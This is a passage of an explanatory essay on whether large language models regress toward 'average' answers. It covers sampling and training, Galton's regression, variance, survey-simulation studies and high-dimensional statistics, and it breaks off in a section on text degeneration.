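# Regression toward the mean in large language model outputs: why models give conventional answers

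## The claim that language models give average answers, and the background to it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to give the same few answers to questions that have many good ones. When asked for a metaphor about time, a model will most likely produce some version of "time is a river". Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made this request 50 times to each of 25 models in *Artificial Hivemind*. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried it on 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but they also found that time is one of the topics on which models' answers vary least.

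People often call language models' tendency to give conventional answers "regression toward the mean", or say that a model gives "the average answer". The statistical phrase goes back to Francis Galton, who noticed in the 1880s that the children of exceptionally tall parents tend to be closer to the average height than their parents are. In a popular version of the claim, human ability follows a bell curve, most people are near the middle, and the model's answers come from the middle too. Some people who hold this view are happy with average answers, since a free, instant recipe or cover letter of average quality is better than what many people could produce alone.

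Whether any of this is right depends partly on how a model produces text.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for what comes next. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

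The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to one. In an invented example, a model given the words "Time is a" assigns "river" a probability of 0.6 and "thief" 0.2, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over thousands of other tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A three-paragraph answer takes a few hundred draws.

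The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, in which each factor depends on everything before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Early draws also affect later ones: once "river" is in the text, tokens about currents and banks become likely and tokens about burglary become unlikely. Operators can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. Values below 1 favour probable tokens more strongly, values above 1 favour them less, and at zero the software takes the most probable token every time.

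The model assigns probabilities to options such as "river" and "thief", then outputs one of them rather than a blend. So if model answers are "average", it can't be because the software averages candidate answers.

### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the probabilities in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in passages from an enormous collection of text. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that came next in the text get a higher probability. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

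Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and anyone can inspect the models' data and code. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Two much shorter rounds followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and another on long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished version.

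A base model continues documents. If the document is a question, the continuation may be an answer, or it may be more questions, as on an exam sheet. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain that the usual way to get answers is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, so that a helpful reply becomes the likely continuation. This produces a rudimentary assistant. To get a dependable one, developers train the model further, which is called fine-tuning.

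Fine-tuning starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference training comes next and raises the probability of answers that people like. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model toward answers the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The Olmo 3 developers used SFT, then DPO, then a round of reinforcement learning that largely rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, use the same sequence to look for the point where a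 model's answers start to resemble one another.

Pretraining and preference training have different targets, which matters for the claim that models give average answers. Pretraining aims to match the distribution of human text. If six in ten comparable passages called time a river and two in ten called it a thief, a perfect predictor would assign those metaphors probabilities of 60% and 20%. Preference training instead raises the probability of whatever wins the comparisons, however rare or common it was in the original text. The stages are not always fully separate, though. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included some instruction data in the 100-billion-token round, so their base model had already been trained on some assistant-style text before fine-tuning.

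### Who makes the claim

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes one version of this claim in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* (2024), an essay for The New Yorker. Chiang argues that art results from making a great many choices. A ten-thousand-word story requires roughly ten thousand, whereas someone who types a hundred-word prompt has made about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest. One way is to "take an average of the choices that other writers have made", which he says is "equivalent to the least interesting choices possible" and is why the result is so often bland.

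Chiang's wording is more careful than the slogan it became. Chiang presents averaging as one of "various ways" to fill in the missing choices. Another is to imitate a particular writer on request, which Chiang criticizes for producing a derivative story. Chiang's wider pessimism doesn't depend on averaging either. In an interview with Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), Chiang found it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work, because a writer's medium is sentences and Chiang could not picture a technology that gives anyone greater control over them.

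Some defenders take the word "average" more literally than Chiang's point requires. Still Water's blog post *Why your AI outputs feel "average"* calls the remark "correct at a fundamental level" because a model represents words as lists of numbers and combines them in weighted sums, and a weighted sum is a kind of average. The arithmetic is fair enough, but these sums are intermediate steps in the computation, and they don't show whether the final text is average. AlphaZero also uses weighted sums, and it plays chess better than any human.

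Researchers have made the claim in more technical forms. In *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, Xie and Xie (2025) argue that generative models are "inherently prone" to regression toward the mean, meaning that their outputs vary less than the real-world data they stand in for. They illustrate this with predicted incomes and generated scientific abstracts. In *Galton's Law of Mediocrity*, Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025) tested models on advertising ideas. They argue that training for next-token likelihood favours frequent patterns and suppresses rare ones, so output drifts toward safe, predictable phrases even as models and datasets grow.

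The fullest statement of this claim is by the management scholar Russ McBride, in *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026). McBride describes language models as machines that find patterns in text and redeploy them, with a bias toward patterns that were frequent in training. McBride concedes that "high-frequency-biased text pattern redeployment machines" would be a more accurate name, but too long. McBride uses "mean" in a "loose metaphorical sense", since the models are "clearly not outputting the simple mean of the training data distribution". In McBride's account, they express the "center of gravity" of a subject, relative to the prompt.

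One of McBride's examples shows how loose the metaphor is. Suppose that 90% of the training text credits Shakespeare with *Hamlet* and 10% credits Marlowe. A model on its ordinary settings will almost always answer Shakespeare, which McBride describes as averaging toward the statistical centre. But Shakespeare is the most common answer, not an average, because two names can't be averaged.

McBride also thinks much better of these machines than the name might suggest, and calls their ability to articulate the centre of gravity of a subject a "superpower", useful for summaries, explanations and most routine strategic work. In McBride's view, however, their architecture prevents them from making novel scientific and strategic breakthroughs. The benchmark results behind that judgment come from models of 2025 and earlier.

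### Four claims in one phrase

These writers use similar words, but they are not all making the same claim. *AI is changing how we write and speak* (Axios, 2026) mixes two claims. It reports a University of Southern California study in which the diversity of writing styles in journals, local news and social media dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release. It also quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, who finds AI writing "soulless" and "mediocre", if grammatical. The study measured how much texts differ from one another, while Mahadevan was judging how good AI writing is, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

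At least four claims hide in the statement that models give average answers:

- Their outputs vary less than human outputs do.
- Their outputs are conventional, meaning that they take the common option where many acceptable options exist.
- Their outputs are mediocre.
- Their outputs cannot be new.

Variety can only be measured across a set of answers, and even a thousand answers from a model don't show whether it lacks variety until someone compares them with a thousand answers from people. Schaeffer and colleagues make this criticism of *Artificial Hivemind*, which has no human answers to the same prompts. If four in five people, asked for a metaphor about time, would also choose a river, the models' answers would be conventional but no less varied than people's.

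Model outputs can also resemble one another without being typical of what people write. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays revised by people with essays revised by models, using a map that places texts of similar meaning close together. The human revisions were small and went in various directions. The models made large revisions, even when told to edit as little as possible, and moved the essays in a common direction, into a region of the map that had held no human-written essays. In a smaller example, 123 of the 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected compare time to a pickpocket, an odd image to recur so often.

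Mediocrity is a judgment of quality, and how it relates to convention depends on the task. The conventional answer to "What was the capital of Japan in the Heian period?" is Kyoto, which is also correct, so a more original answer would be worse. Chiang's inference that common choices are uninteresting is strongest for fiction, since readers of fiction want to be surprised, but even there an uncommon choice can be a bad one. For one experiment, Fortier and colleagues had the model Claude help write deliberately implausible metaphors, one of which begins "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". This is unconventional, but whether it is better than the river metaphor is a matter of taste.

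Good answers can also be too similar. Xie and Xie worry that when many people rely on the same capable model, each gets a strong idea but the group ends up with fewer distinct ideas. No single output need be poor, so calling this outcome mediocrity, as the title of Keon and colleagues' paper suggests, misses the problem. Even in a post that insists on averaging, Still Water grants that the results "can seem well above average".

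The claim about novelty is the strongest of the four, because it concerns what a model can produce at all, while the others concern what it usually produces. McBride supports it by arguing that rare combinations get so little probability that they are "practically inaccessible". Low probability alone is not enough to show this. An answer with a one in a thousand chance on each draw has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand independent draws. Whether it is accessible in practice depends on how many draws someone can make and whether they would recognise the good one, and a different prompt changes the odds.

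A program that printed random passages from a great library would never produce anything new, but its output would be as varied as human writing, often unconventional and sometimes brilliant. So a lack of novelty doesn't imply sameness or poor quality. Chiang agrees that novelty alone doesn't make a piece of writing worth having. An apology is valuable if it is sincere, however many people have said "I'm sorry" before, and a work of art does not have to be "utterly unlike every prior piece of art" to be worth something. Chiang's deepest objection is that nobody means the words a model produces, and that objection would stand even if the words were varied, surprising and new.

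## What "average" can mean for a piece of text

Five people report how many books they read last month: 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7. Their average could be any of three numbers. The mean, the sum divided by the number of answers, is 3, although nobody read 3 books. The median, the middle answer when they are in order of size, is 2. The mode, the most common answer, is 1.

Text answers have modes, because a mode requires only a count of how often each answer occurs. They have no obvious mean, because a mean requires numbers. They have no obvious median either. A median requires an order, and although answers can be sorted alphabetically, the middle one isn't what people mean by an average answer.

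Even the mode depends on what counts as the same answer. "Time is a river" and "Time is a river that never stops" are different strings, and each might occur only once in 50 answers. Someone counting metaphors instead of strings would count both as "river". The 80.5% that Schaeffer and colleagues found comes from this kind of count.

In long texts, the mode, or most probable text, doesn't resemble a typical output, which is one whose probability is close to what random draws usually have. If one token has a probability of 0.6 at every step of a 100-token answer, whatever came before, the most probable answer repeats that token 100 times. A random draw contains it about 60 times, and the chance of getting it all 100 times is less than one in ten billion trillion.

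To compute an average for text, researchers first have to turn the text into numbers. One way is an embedding, a list of numbers that a program assigns to each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Anyone can average the lists, but the result may not match any text, and a different embedding program would give a different average. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by having the people evaluating a model choose which features matter and averaging those. In one experiment, Rios-Sialer asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse. By default the nurse was a woman in a heterosexual relationship, and when the opening words made the nurse a man, same-sex relationships became more common. If an evaluator scored a female nurse as 1 and a male nurse as 0, the average might be 0.9, which would describe the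 set of stories but not any single story, since each one scores either 0 or 1.

### Galton's regression toward the mean

"Regression toward the mean" has a more exact meaning in statistics than in popular use. Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples. Galton multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches, which Galton called "the level of mediocrity", meaning the middle. The children of tall mid-parents were also tall, but on average only two-thirds as far above 68¼ inches as the mid-parents were. The children of short mid-parents were, on average, two-thirds as far below it.

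Statisticians now usually express this using the standard deviation and the correlation. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean, and its square is the variance. The correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one (negative values mean that one falls as the other rises). When the relation is a straight line, someone who is $z$ standard deviations above average on one quantity has an expected value $\rho z$ standard deviations above average on the other, where $\rho$ is the correlation. Galton's two-thirds is a ratio of inches. Mid-parent heights vary less than individual heights because averaging two people evens out extremes, and adjusting for this gives a correlation of about 0.47. If we round that to 0.5, parents who are 2 standard deviations above average have children whose expected height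 is 1 standard deviation above average.

The spread of heights in a population can stay the same from one generation to the next despite regression toward the mean. Galton asked why each generation has as many very tall men as the last, when tall men rarely have equally tall parents. He answered that two processes are at work, "one concentrative and the other dispersive". Children's expected heights are closer to the average than their parents' heights, but their actual heights scatter around the expected ones, which restores exactly the spread that was lost. If the population variance is 1 and the correlation between parents' and children's heights is 0.5, the expected heights have a variance of 0.5², or 0.25, and the scatter around them has a variance of 0.75, for a total of 1.

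Galton wrote the same balance as an equation:

$$v^2\frac{p^2}{2} + f^2 = p^2$$

Here $v$ is the two-thirds, $p$ is the spread of the whole population (1.7 inches) and $f$ is the spread of children around the height expected from their parents (1.5 inches). Galton measured spread as the distance from the middle within which half the people fall, but the equation has the same form for standard deviations. His measurements fit it almost perfectly, since 0.64 plus 2.25 is 2.89, which is 1.7 squared.

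Regression also works backwards, from children to parents. The parents of tall children are, on average, closer to the mean height than their children are, even though parents don't inherit height from their children. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, therefore calls regression a point about statistics rather than genetics. Galton also gave a biological explanation, in which a child inherits partly from remote and mostly ordinary ancestors, who dilute the parents' peculiarities. Historians often say that Galton dropped such explanations after 1885 in favour of a purely statistical one, but Krashniak and Lamm (2021) argue against this account in *Francis Galton's regression towards mediocrity and the stability of types*.

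To show regression toward the mean without heredity, Senn simulated two blood pressure readings for each of 1,000 people, with no treatment in between. Among the 285 people whose first reading was high, the second was more than 2 points lower on average. A doctor who saw only those people might think they had improved. But across all 1,000 people, the average and the spread were nearly the same both times.

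Regression toward the mean can therefore occur without any change in the spread. People say that language models shrink the spread, and Xie and Xie use Galton's phrase for this shrinkage. Galton's law gives no reason to expect it, but his arithmetic shows one way to produce it, which is to keep the expected values and leave out the scatter around them.

### Reporting an expected value or drawing at random

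Galton built a device of pulleys and weights for predicting a child's height from the parents' heights. The operator set one weight to the father's height and another to the mother's, which moved a third weight. A mark at the centre of the third weight showed the child's most probable height. This weight was 3 inches long so that the child's real height had an even chance of falling between its upper and lower edges.

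Suppose someone used this device to make up heights for all 928 children. If they wrote down the central mark each time, the list would have only 22% of the real variance (0.64 out of 2.89) and hardly any very tall or very short people. If they instead drew each height at random around the mark, with the scatter implied by the length of the weight, the list would have all of the real variance, even though it used the same information about the parents.

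The general rule behind this is the law of total variance. For an outcome $Y$, such as height, and a context $c$, such as the parents' heights,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid c]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid c)\big]$$

The first term is the variance between contexts, or how much the expected outcome changes from one context to another. The second is the average variance within a context, or how much outcomes differ among people with the same context. At a correlation of 0.5, the first term is a quarter of the total variance and the second is three-quarters. A program that outputs the expected value for each context keeps only the first term, so its outputs have half the real standard deviation. A program that draws from the distribution for each context keeps both terms.

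Random draws are worse forecasts, however. With a correlation of 0.5 and the population variance again set to 1, the expected value has a mean squared error of 0.75, while a random draw has an error of 1.5 because its own scatter adds to that of the real height. A forecaster should therefore report the expected value, and someone who wants a realistic population should draw at random. Neither program does both well if it gives only one answer per person.

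### Which training goal gives which average

The kind of average a program learns to give depends on how its training scores mistakes, as the example of the five readers shows.

| Scoring rule | What minimises the expected penalty | For the five readers |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error: the square of the distance from the true answer | The mean | 3 |
| Absolute error: the distance itself | The median | 2 |
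| All-or-nothing: every wrong answer costs the same | The mode | 1 |
| Log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer | The whole distribution | 40% on 1, and 20% each on 2, 4 and 7 |

A guess of 3 has a lower total squared error (26) than a guess of 2 (31), because squaring gives extra weight to the distance from the reader with 7 books. With absolute error, 2 is the better guess, off by a total of 9 compared with 10 for 3. If only exact matches count, the best guess is 1, which is right twice.

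Pretraining uses log loss, so the penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, not on a single guess. If token $i$ really comes next with frequency $q_i$ and the model gives it probability $p_i$, the average penalty is

$$L = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

This is smallest when every $p_i$ equals $q_i$, so a model that exaggerates the most common choice has a higher log loss. Suppose that writers always call time either a river or a thief, and choose the river 60% of the time. A model that gives the river 60% has an average loss of 0.67 (with natural logarithms). A model that gives it 99% has a slightly lower loss when the writer chooses the river but a much higher loss when the writer chooses the thief, so its average loss is 1.85. At 100%, the average loss would be infinite.

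Next-token prediction therefore doesn't by itself favour the mean or the mode. If a model minimised log loss perfectly, and its software sampled tokens with exactly the probabilities it assigned, its answers would be as varied as the text it learned from. Keon and colleagues' argument that training for likelihood suppresses rare patterns can't be true of this ideal model, but it may be true of real ones, which learn imperfectly, are trained further with other goals, and usually run with settings that change the token probabilities.

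### Xie and Xie's two experiments

Xie and Xie tested whether ChatGPT's output varies less than real data. Their first experiment used 6,041 respondents from the American National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979. They asked ChatGPT to predict each person's income in 2004 from three levels of information: age, race and gender; those plus occupation; and all of those plus the person's incomes in five earlier years between 1994 and 2002. With only age, race and gender, the predictions varied far less than the real incomes. The spread grew as the information became more detailed, but they still saw some regression toward the mean when past incomes were included.

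Text lacks "a direct representation of mean and variance", so one study used the average embedding similarity within a set of texts as a substitute. It took 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers and had ChatGPT write new ones from four levels of information: the paper's subject, its title, a summary of the abstract, and the full abstract with a request to refine it. The less information ChatGPT received, the more its abstracts resembled one another. Only the refined versions of full abstracts came close to the variety of the originals.

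The income experiment is weak evidence that models give average answers when they could give varied ones, because the model was asked to predict incomes. Age, race and gender are weak predictors of income, so a careful human forecaster who knew nothing else would also give nearly the same figure to everyone in a group. Those forecasts would be good even though real incomes would vary much more. Xie and Xie also don't report the temperature they used. At a temperature of zero, the model would give identical incomes to people with identical descriptions, whatever distribution it had learned.

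The abstracts are better evidence because a request for an abstract is a request for one example, and there is no expected value for an abstract that a cautious forecaster could give instead. If ChatGPT had matched the distribution of real abstracts on each subject, its abstracts would have been as varied as the originals even at the first level, but they were less varied. The fourth level is weaker evidence, since edited versions of 2,000 different abstracts will naturally differ from one another.

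### Why the spread was too small

Xie and Xie give two explanations for the loss of variance. The more fundamental one, in their view, is that human life is infinitely varied while a model has a finite number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model therefore has to treat similar cases alike and loses their individual differences. They conclude that the variance a model can represent has an upper limit well below the variance of real life.

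A model with few parameters can still produce varied output. A normal curve has only two parameters, its mean and standard deviation, and it can be as wide as one likes. A program that picks every token with equal probability needs no learned parameters, and its output is more varied than all of human literature, although it is gibberish. Having few parameters limits the detail a model can represent. A small model may be unable to tell which of two nurses earns more, but it can still represent how widely nurses' incomes differ and draw from that range. The differences it can't explain move from the first term of the law of total variance to the second, and the sum stays the same.

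*When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* (2026), the version of the article accepted by the *Chinese Journal of Sociology*, argues from finite training data instead of finite parameters. This is a better argument for rare cases, since something that happens to one person in a million will probably be missing from a sample of a thousand. But it doesn't explain why predictions for a large, well-documented group would bunch together, because a few hundred incomes are enough for a fair estimate of how widely incomes vary.

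Xie and Xie's other explanation for what they call an "inevitable" loss of variance is how software picks tokens. Operators often run models at temperatures below 1 or exclude improbable tokens, and both practices reduce variety. But operators can change these settings, so this explanation doesn't show that the loss is inevitable.

Xie and Xie find that more detailed prompts bring back variance. They present this result as a remedy, but it is the best clue to what went wrong. They explain the increase with the law of total variance, arguing that as contexts become more specific, the variance between contexts grows a lot and the variance within them shrinks only a little, so the total rises.

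The total variance of a calibrated sampler's outputs stays the same however much detail the context gives. A calibrated sampler is a program that gives each answer in each context as often as it occurs in reality. Suppose that age, race and gender account for 10% of the variance in incomes, and that adding occupation and past incomes raises this to 60% (both figures are invented). With the short description, 10% of the variance in the sampler's outputs is between contexts and 90% is within them. With the long description, the split is 60% and 40%. The total is 100% of the real variance in both cases, because the outputs follow the real distribution of incomes. A program that reports expected values instead has no variance within contexts, so its total rises from 10% to 60%.

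So the rise that Xie and Xie found shows that ChatGPT was not a calibrated sampler. It could also have understated the differences between groups, but at Level 1 people with the same age, race and gender got "essentially the same mean-centered responses", which puts the variance within each group close to zero. Detailed prompts helped by supplying facts that distinguished one person from another, but they didn't restore the missing spread within groups.

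### The same shortfall in simulated surveys

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) measured the spread within a context more directly. It used vignettes, short descriptions of an imaginary person or situation that respondents rate on a scale. The study sampled 200 answers per vignette from each model and calculated their standard deviation. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions varied less than people did. The base models' answers were less stable and often invalid, so the study warns against trusting those models.

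Surveys suit this question because their answers are often numbers, so they have means and variances. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that studies consistently find too little variance in simulated samples, and that models are better at describing the distribution of a group's answers than at producing answers with that distribution. This is more evidence against the idea that models lack the capacity to represent variety. A model that can state that 30% of a group disagrees, but answers "agree" nearly every time it plays a member of the group, has the distribution available but doesn't sample from it.

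A model could also do well on old surveys because it saw the results in training. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out by registering their predictions before anyone had answered the questions. They gave GPT-4.1 the demographic profile and 258 earlier answers of each of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents, then had it answer 22 new questions as that person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for a new sample of residents who later took the survey. The temperature was 0.3, which probably accounts for some of the lost variance.

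Narrow answers aren't necessarily good averages, though. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared simulated and human answers in four datasets. In three of them, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was typically 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 times that of the human answers. In the fourth it was 0.99 times, but that comparison rests on four political questions put to GPT-3, a much older model. The 0.63 and 0.49 figures come from runs at a temperature of zero, where all the spread had to come from differences between the simulated people's profiles.

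In the dataset with the ratio of 0.63, GPT-4.1's answers explained only 4.4% of the variance in how people departed from the average answer to each question. If its answers had been true expected values, their variance would also have been about 4.4% of the human variance, and their standard deviation about 0.21 times the human one. The actual standard deviation was three times that. GPT-4.1's answers therefore varied less than people's, but they still differed from person to person much more than their accuracy justified. Ahn and colleagues found that giving everyone the average human answer was slightly more accurate, scoring 76.9 out of 100 against the model's 75.8.

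Restoring the spread also doesn't make the answers fit the right people. In the same dataset, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the predictions matched individuals less well. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the law of total variance to split human variance into two parts, the variation in one person's answers from day to day and the lasting differences between people. Variation across repeated samples from the same model doesn't establish that the model has reproduced those lasting differences.

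Answers without a numerical scale have no mean. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models in a simulated shopping survey, in which promotions made some brands more attractive than others. Several models' choices closely tracked the brands' relative appeal. Within a given condition, however, the models tended to settle on one answer where people would have varied, which the study calls "mode-seeking". The mode here is the model's own most common answer, which need not be the one people would give most often.

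## Whether the bell-curve picture holds in spaces of many dimensions

People who place model outputs in the middle of a bell curve usually assume four things:

1. A single scale can rank all possible outputs.
2. Human outputs crowd the middle of that scale.
3. Models produce outputs from the middle.
4. Excellent or new work lies in the tails.

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly uses this picture to explain why models seem less brilliant as they become more accurate. The article says that "when you reduce the standard deviation, you cut off the tails", which removes the good surprises along with the errors. Rios-Sialer also values the tails, arguing that a model that suppresses rare outputs loses the most informative ones. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) rejects the picture and lists regression to the mean among the "folk theories"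 that use one real feature of these systems to explain the whole.

Texts differ from one another in many ways at once, and distributions with many dimensions (separate ways of varying) behave very differently from the bell curve of people's heights, the familiar example that makes these assumptions seem natural.

### One scale or many

Versions of the bell-curve picture differ in what the scale measures. In the popular version it measures ability, so an output from the middle is of average quality. In McBride's version it measures frequency in the training text. The same output can rank completely differently on these two scales. For example, the textbook proof of Pythagoras's theorem is probably the most common one, and it is fully correct.

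McBride describes token frequencies as following a power law, in which a few tokens take most of the probability and thousands of others trail off toward zero. On a chart, the common options are all at one end rather than in the middle, so this isn't a bell curve either. McBride's is the fullest defence of the idea that models articulate the "mean", and it therefore doesn't need a bell curve.

Judges can place texts on a single scale by scoring each one out of ten. But a dull, accurate cover letter and a lively one full of mistakes might both get a 5, so a writer aiming for a 5 wouldn't know which to write. The score is useful for comparing quality, but it doesn't show how the letters differ.

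### The likeliest sequence is not a usual one

The 100-token answer in the previous section works like 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of flips is 100 heads, just as the most probable answer repeats one token throughout. But 100 heads has a probability of about 6.5 in $10^{23}$, so it practically never occurs.

Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely than the sequence with 100 heads. But there is only one sequence with 100 heads, and there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ with 60, which have a combined probability of 8%. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads account for about 97% of all results.

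Information theorists call the usual results the typical set. They measure the information in an outcome of probability $p$ as $-\log_2 p$ bits, so rarer outcomes carry more information. The entropy $H$ of a distribution is the average information in one draw:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For this coin, $H$ is 0.97 bits per flip. A sequence belongs to the typical set if its information per flip is close to $H$. Every sequence with 60 heads has 0.97 bits per flip, while the sequence of 100 heads has only 0.74. As the number of flips grows, the chance that a random sequence is typical approaches 1, however strictly one defines "close".

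The number of heads in this example almost exactly follows a bell curve centred at 60, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The sequence that takes the common option every time is 8 standard deviations above the centre. So "models always take the most common option" and "models produce the middle" contradict each other here, although people often use them interchangeably.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) applies this reasoning to text. Even if the most likely word has a probability of 45% at every step, random sampling picks it ten times in a row only about once in 2,900 attempts.

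### The empty centre

With measurements instead of coin flips, the centre might seem a safer place to look for ordinary outputs. Suppose each text had 1,000 unrelated features, and each feature followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (A thousand is not an extravagant number. According to Aboulalaâ, a language model summarises the text so far in a list of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 numbers.) The distance of a text from the centre, where every feature is exactly average, is

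$$r = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_{1000}^2}$$

Each square is 1 on average, so the sum is about 1,000 and the distance is about 31.6. The individual squares vary a lot, but over 1,000 of them the high and low values nearly cancel out. About 99.7% of texts would lie between 29.5 and 33.7 units from the centre, and the chance of finding one within half the usual distance of the centre is less than 1 in $10^{138}$.

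The centre is still the point of highest probability density, so a tiny region there is more likely to contain a text than an equally tiny region anywhere else. But very little of the space is near the centre. In 1,000 dimensions, halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by $2^{1000}$, so nearly all the texts are further out.

Two random texts in this example are about 44.7 units apart, so each is closer to the centre than to the other. The centre therefore summarises the collection well, although it is very unlike a typical text in it.

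This also shows how slight regression toward the mean can become obvious when it affects every feature. Suppose a model's outputs had a standard deviation of 0.9 on each feature instead of 1. Nobody who looked at one feature in a handful of outputs would notice, but the outputs would typically be 28.5 units from the centre, where almost no human text lies.

### Daniels's search for an average man

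The same thing happens with human bodies, even though each measurement on its own clusters around the mean. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, looked for average men among 4,063 members of the US Air Force's flying personnel, using ten measurements that matter for clothing. A man counted as average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range at least about as wide as a clothing size. Between 24% and 31% of the men were average on each measurement except neck circumference, where rounding to whole centimetres raised the share to 42%.

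Daniels then removed the men who were not average, one measurement at a time. The last column below shows how many would have remained if the measurements had been unrelated, calculated from the share of all the men who were average on each measurement.

| Measurement | Men still average on everything so far | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
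| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Vertical trunk circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Body measurements are correlated (tall men tend to have long arms), so more than three times as many men remained after four measurements as would have if the measurements were independent. Still, no man was average on all ten. Daniels also checked 100 more measurements of one of the two men who had been average on nine, and the man fell outside the middle 40% of the population on 38 of them.

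Daniels concluded that the average man is very rare and very hard to fit, although designers had treated him as the most common customer and the easiest to fit. A tailor could build a dummy with all ten average measurements, but no man in the survey would have matched it. A model that produced the middle on every feature would resemble that dummy, so even if models did produce the middle, their outputs wouldn't necessarily be like most people's.

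### Conventional in every respect

Many features of a text are choices between options instead of measurements. A story can begin with the weather or with someone speaking, and it can end in a reconciliation or a funeral. Suppose a story has 20 such features, all independent, and 70% of human writers choose the commonest option for each. The average story then takes the common option 14 times and something less common 6 times. The share of human stories that take the common option every time is

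$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$$

or about 1 in 1,250. Such a story is rare, yet it is conventional in every respect.

If a model takes the most common option 95% of the time on each feature, about 36% of its stories will take it on all 20, roughly 450 times the human share. A reader could infer little from one common option, because most human stories have it too, but would have good reason to suspect a machine after seeing all 20. This can explain why people find model prose both bland and easy to recognise, since each choice is common in human writing but the full combination is rare. It also fits the finding in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models' revisions moved essays into a region of the map with no human-written essays.

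The 95% is invented, and the mathematics doesn't require a model to be so predictable. A model that had learned the 70% shares correctly and drew from them at random would write the all-conventional story once in 1,250 attempts, as people do. This is the core of Lin's objection, which is that people confuse the distribution a model has learned with the samples they see, and that bland output is a product choice rather than a mathematical necessity. Lin attributes the "assistant voice" to defaults such as low temperatures and long, cautious instructions from the developer.

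The objection works against the claim that models must produce bland text, but it is weaker against the claim that they usually do. As Lin also notes, most products run on fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning has raised the shares from 70% to 95%, even perfectly faithful sampling will give mostly conventional stories. Fine-tuning is still a developer's choice, but a user can't reverse it by changing a setting.

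### Human text is not the most probable text

Researchers ran into the difference between likely text and normal text while models were still weak. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue passages from the web, and compared the results with human text. They used a measure called perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

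$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 12 means that the text was as hard for the model to predict, on average, as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

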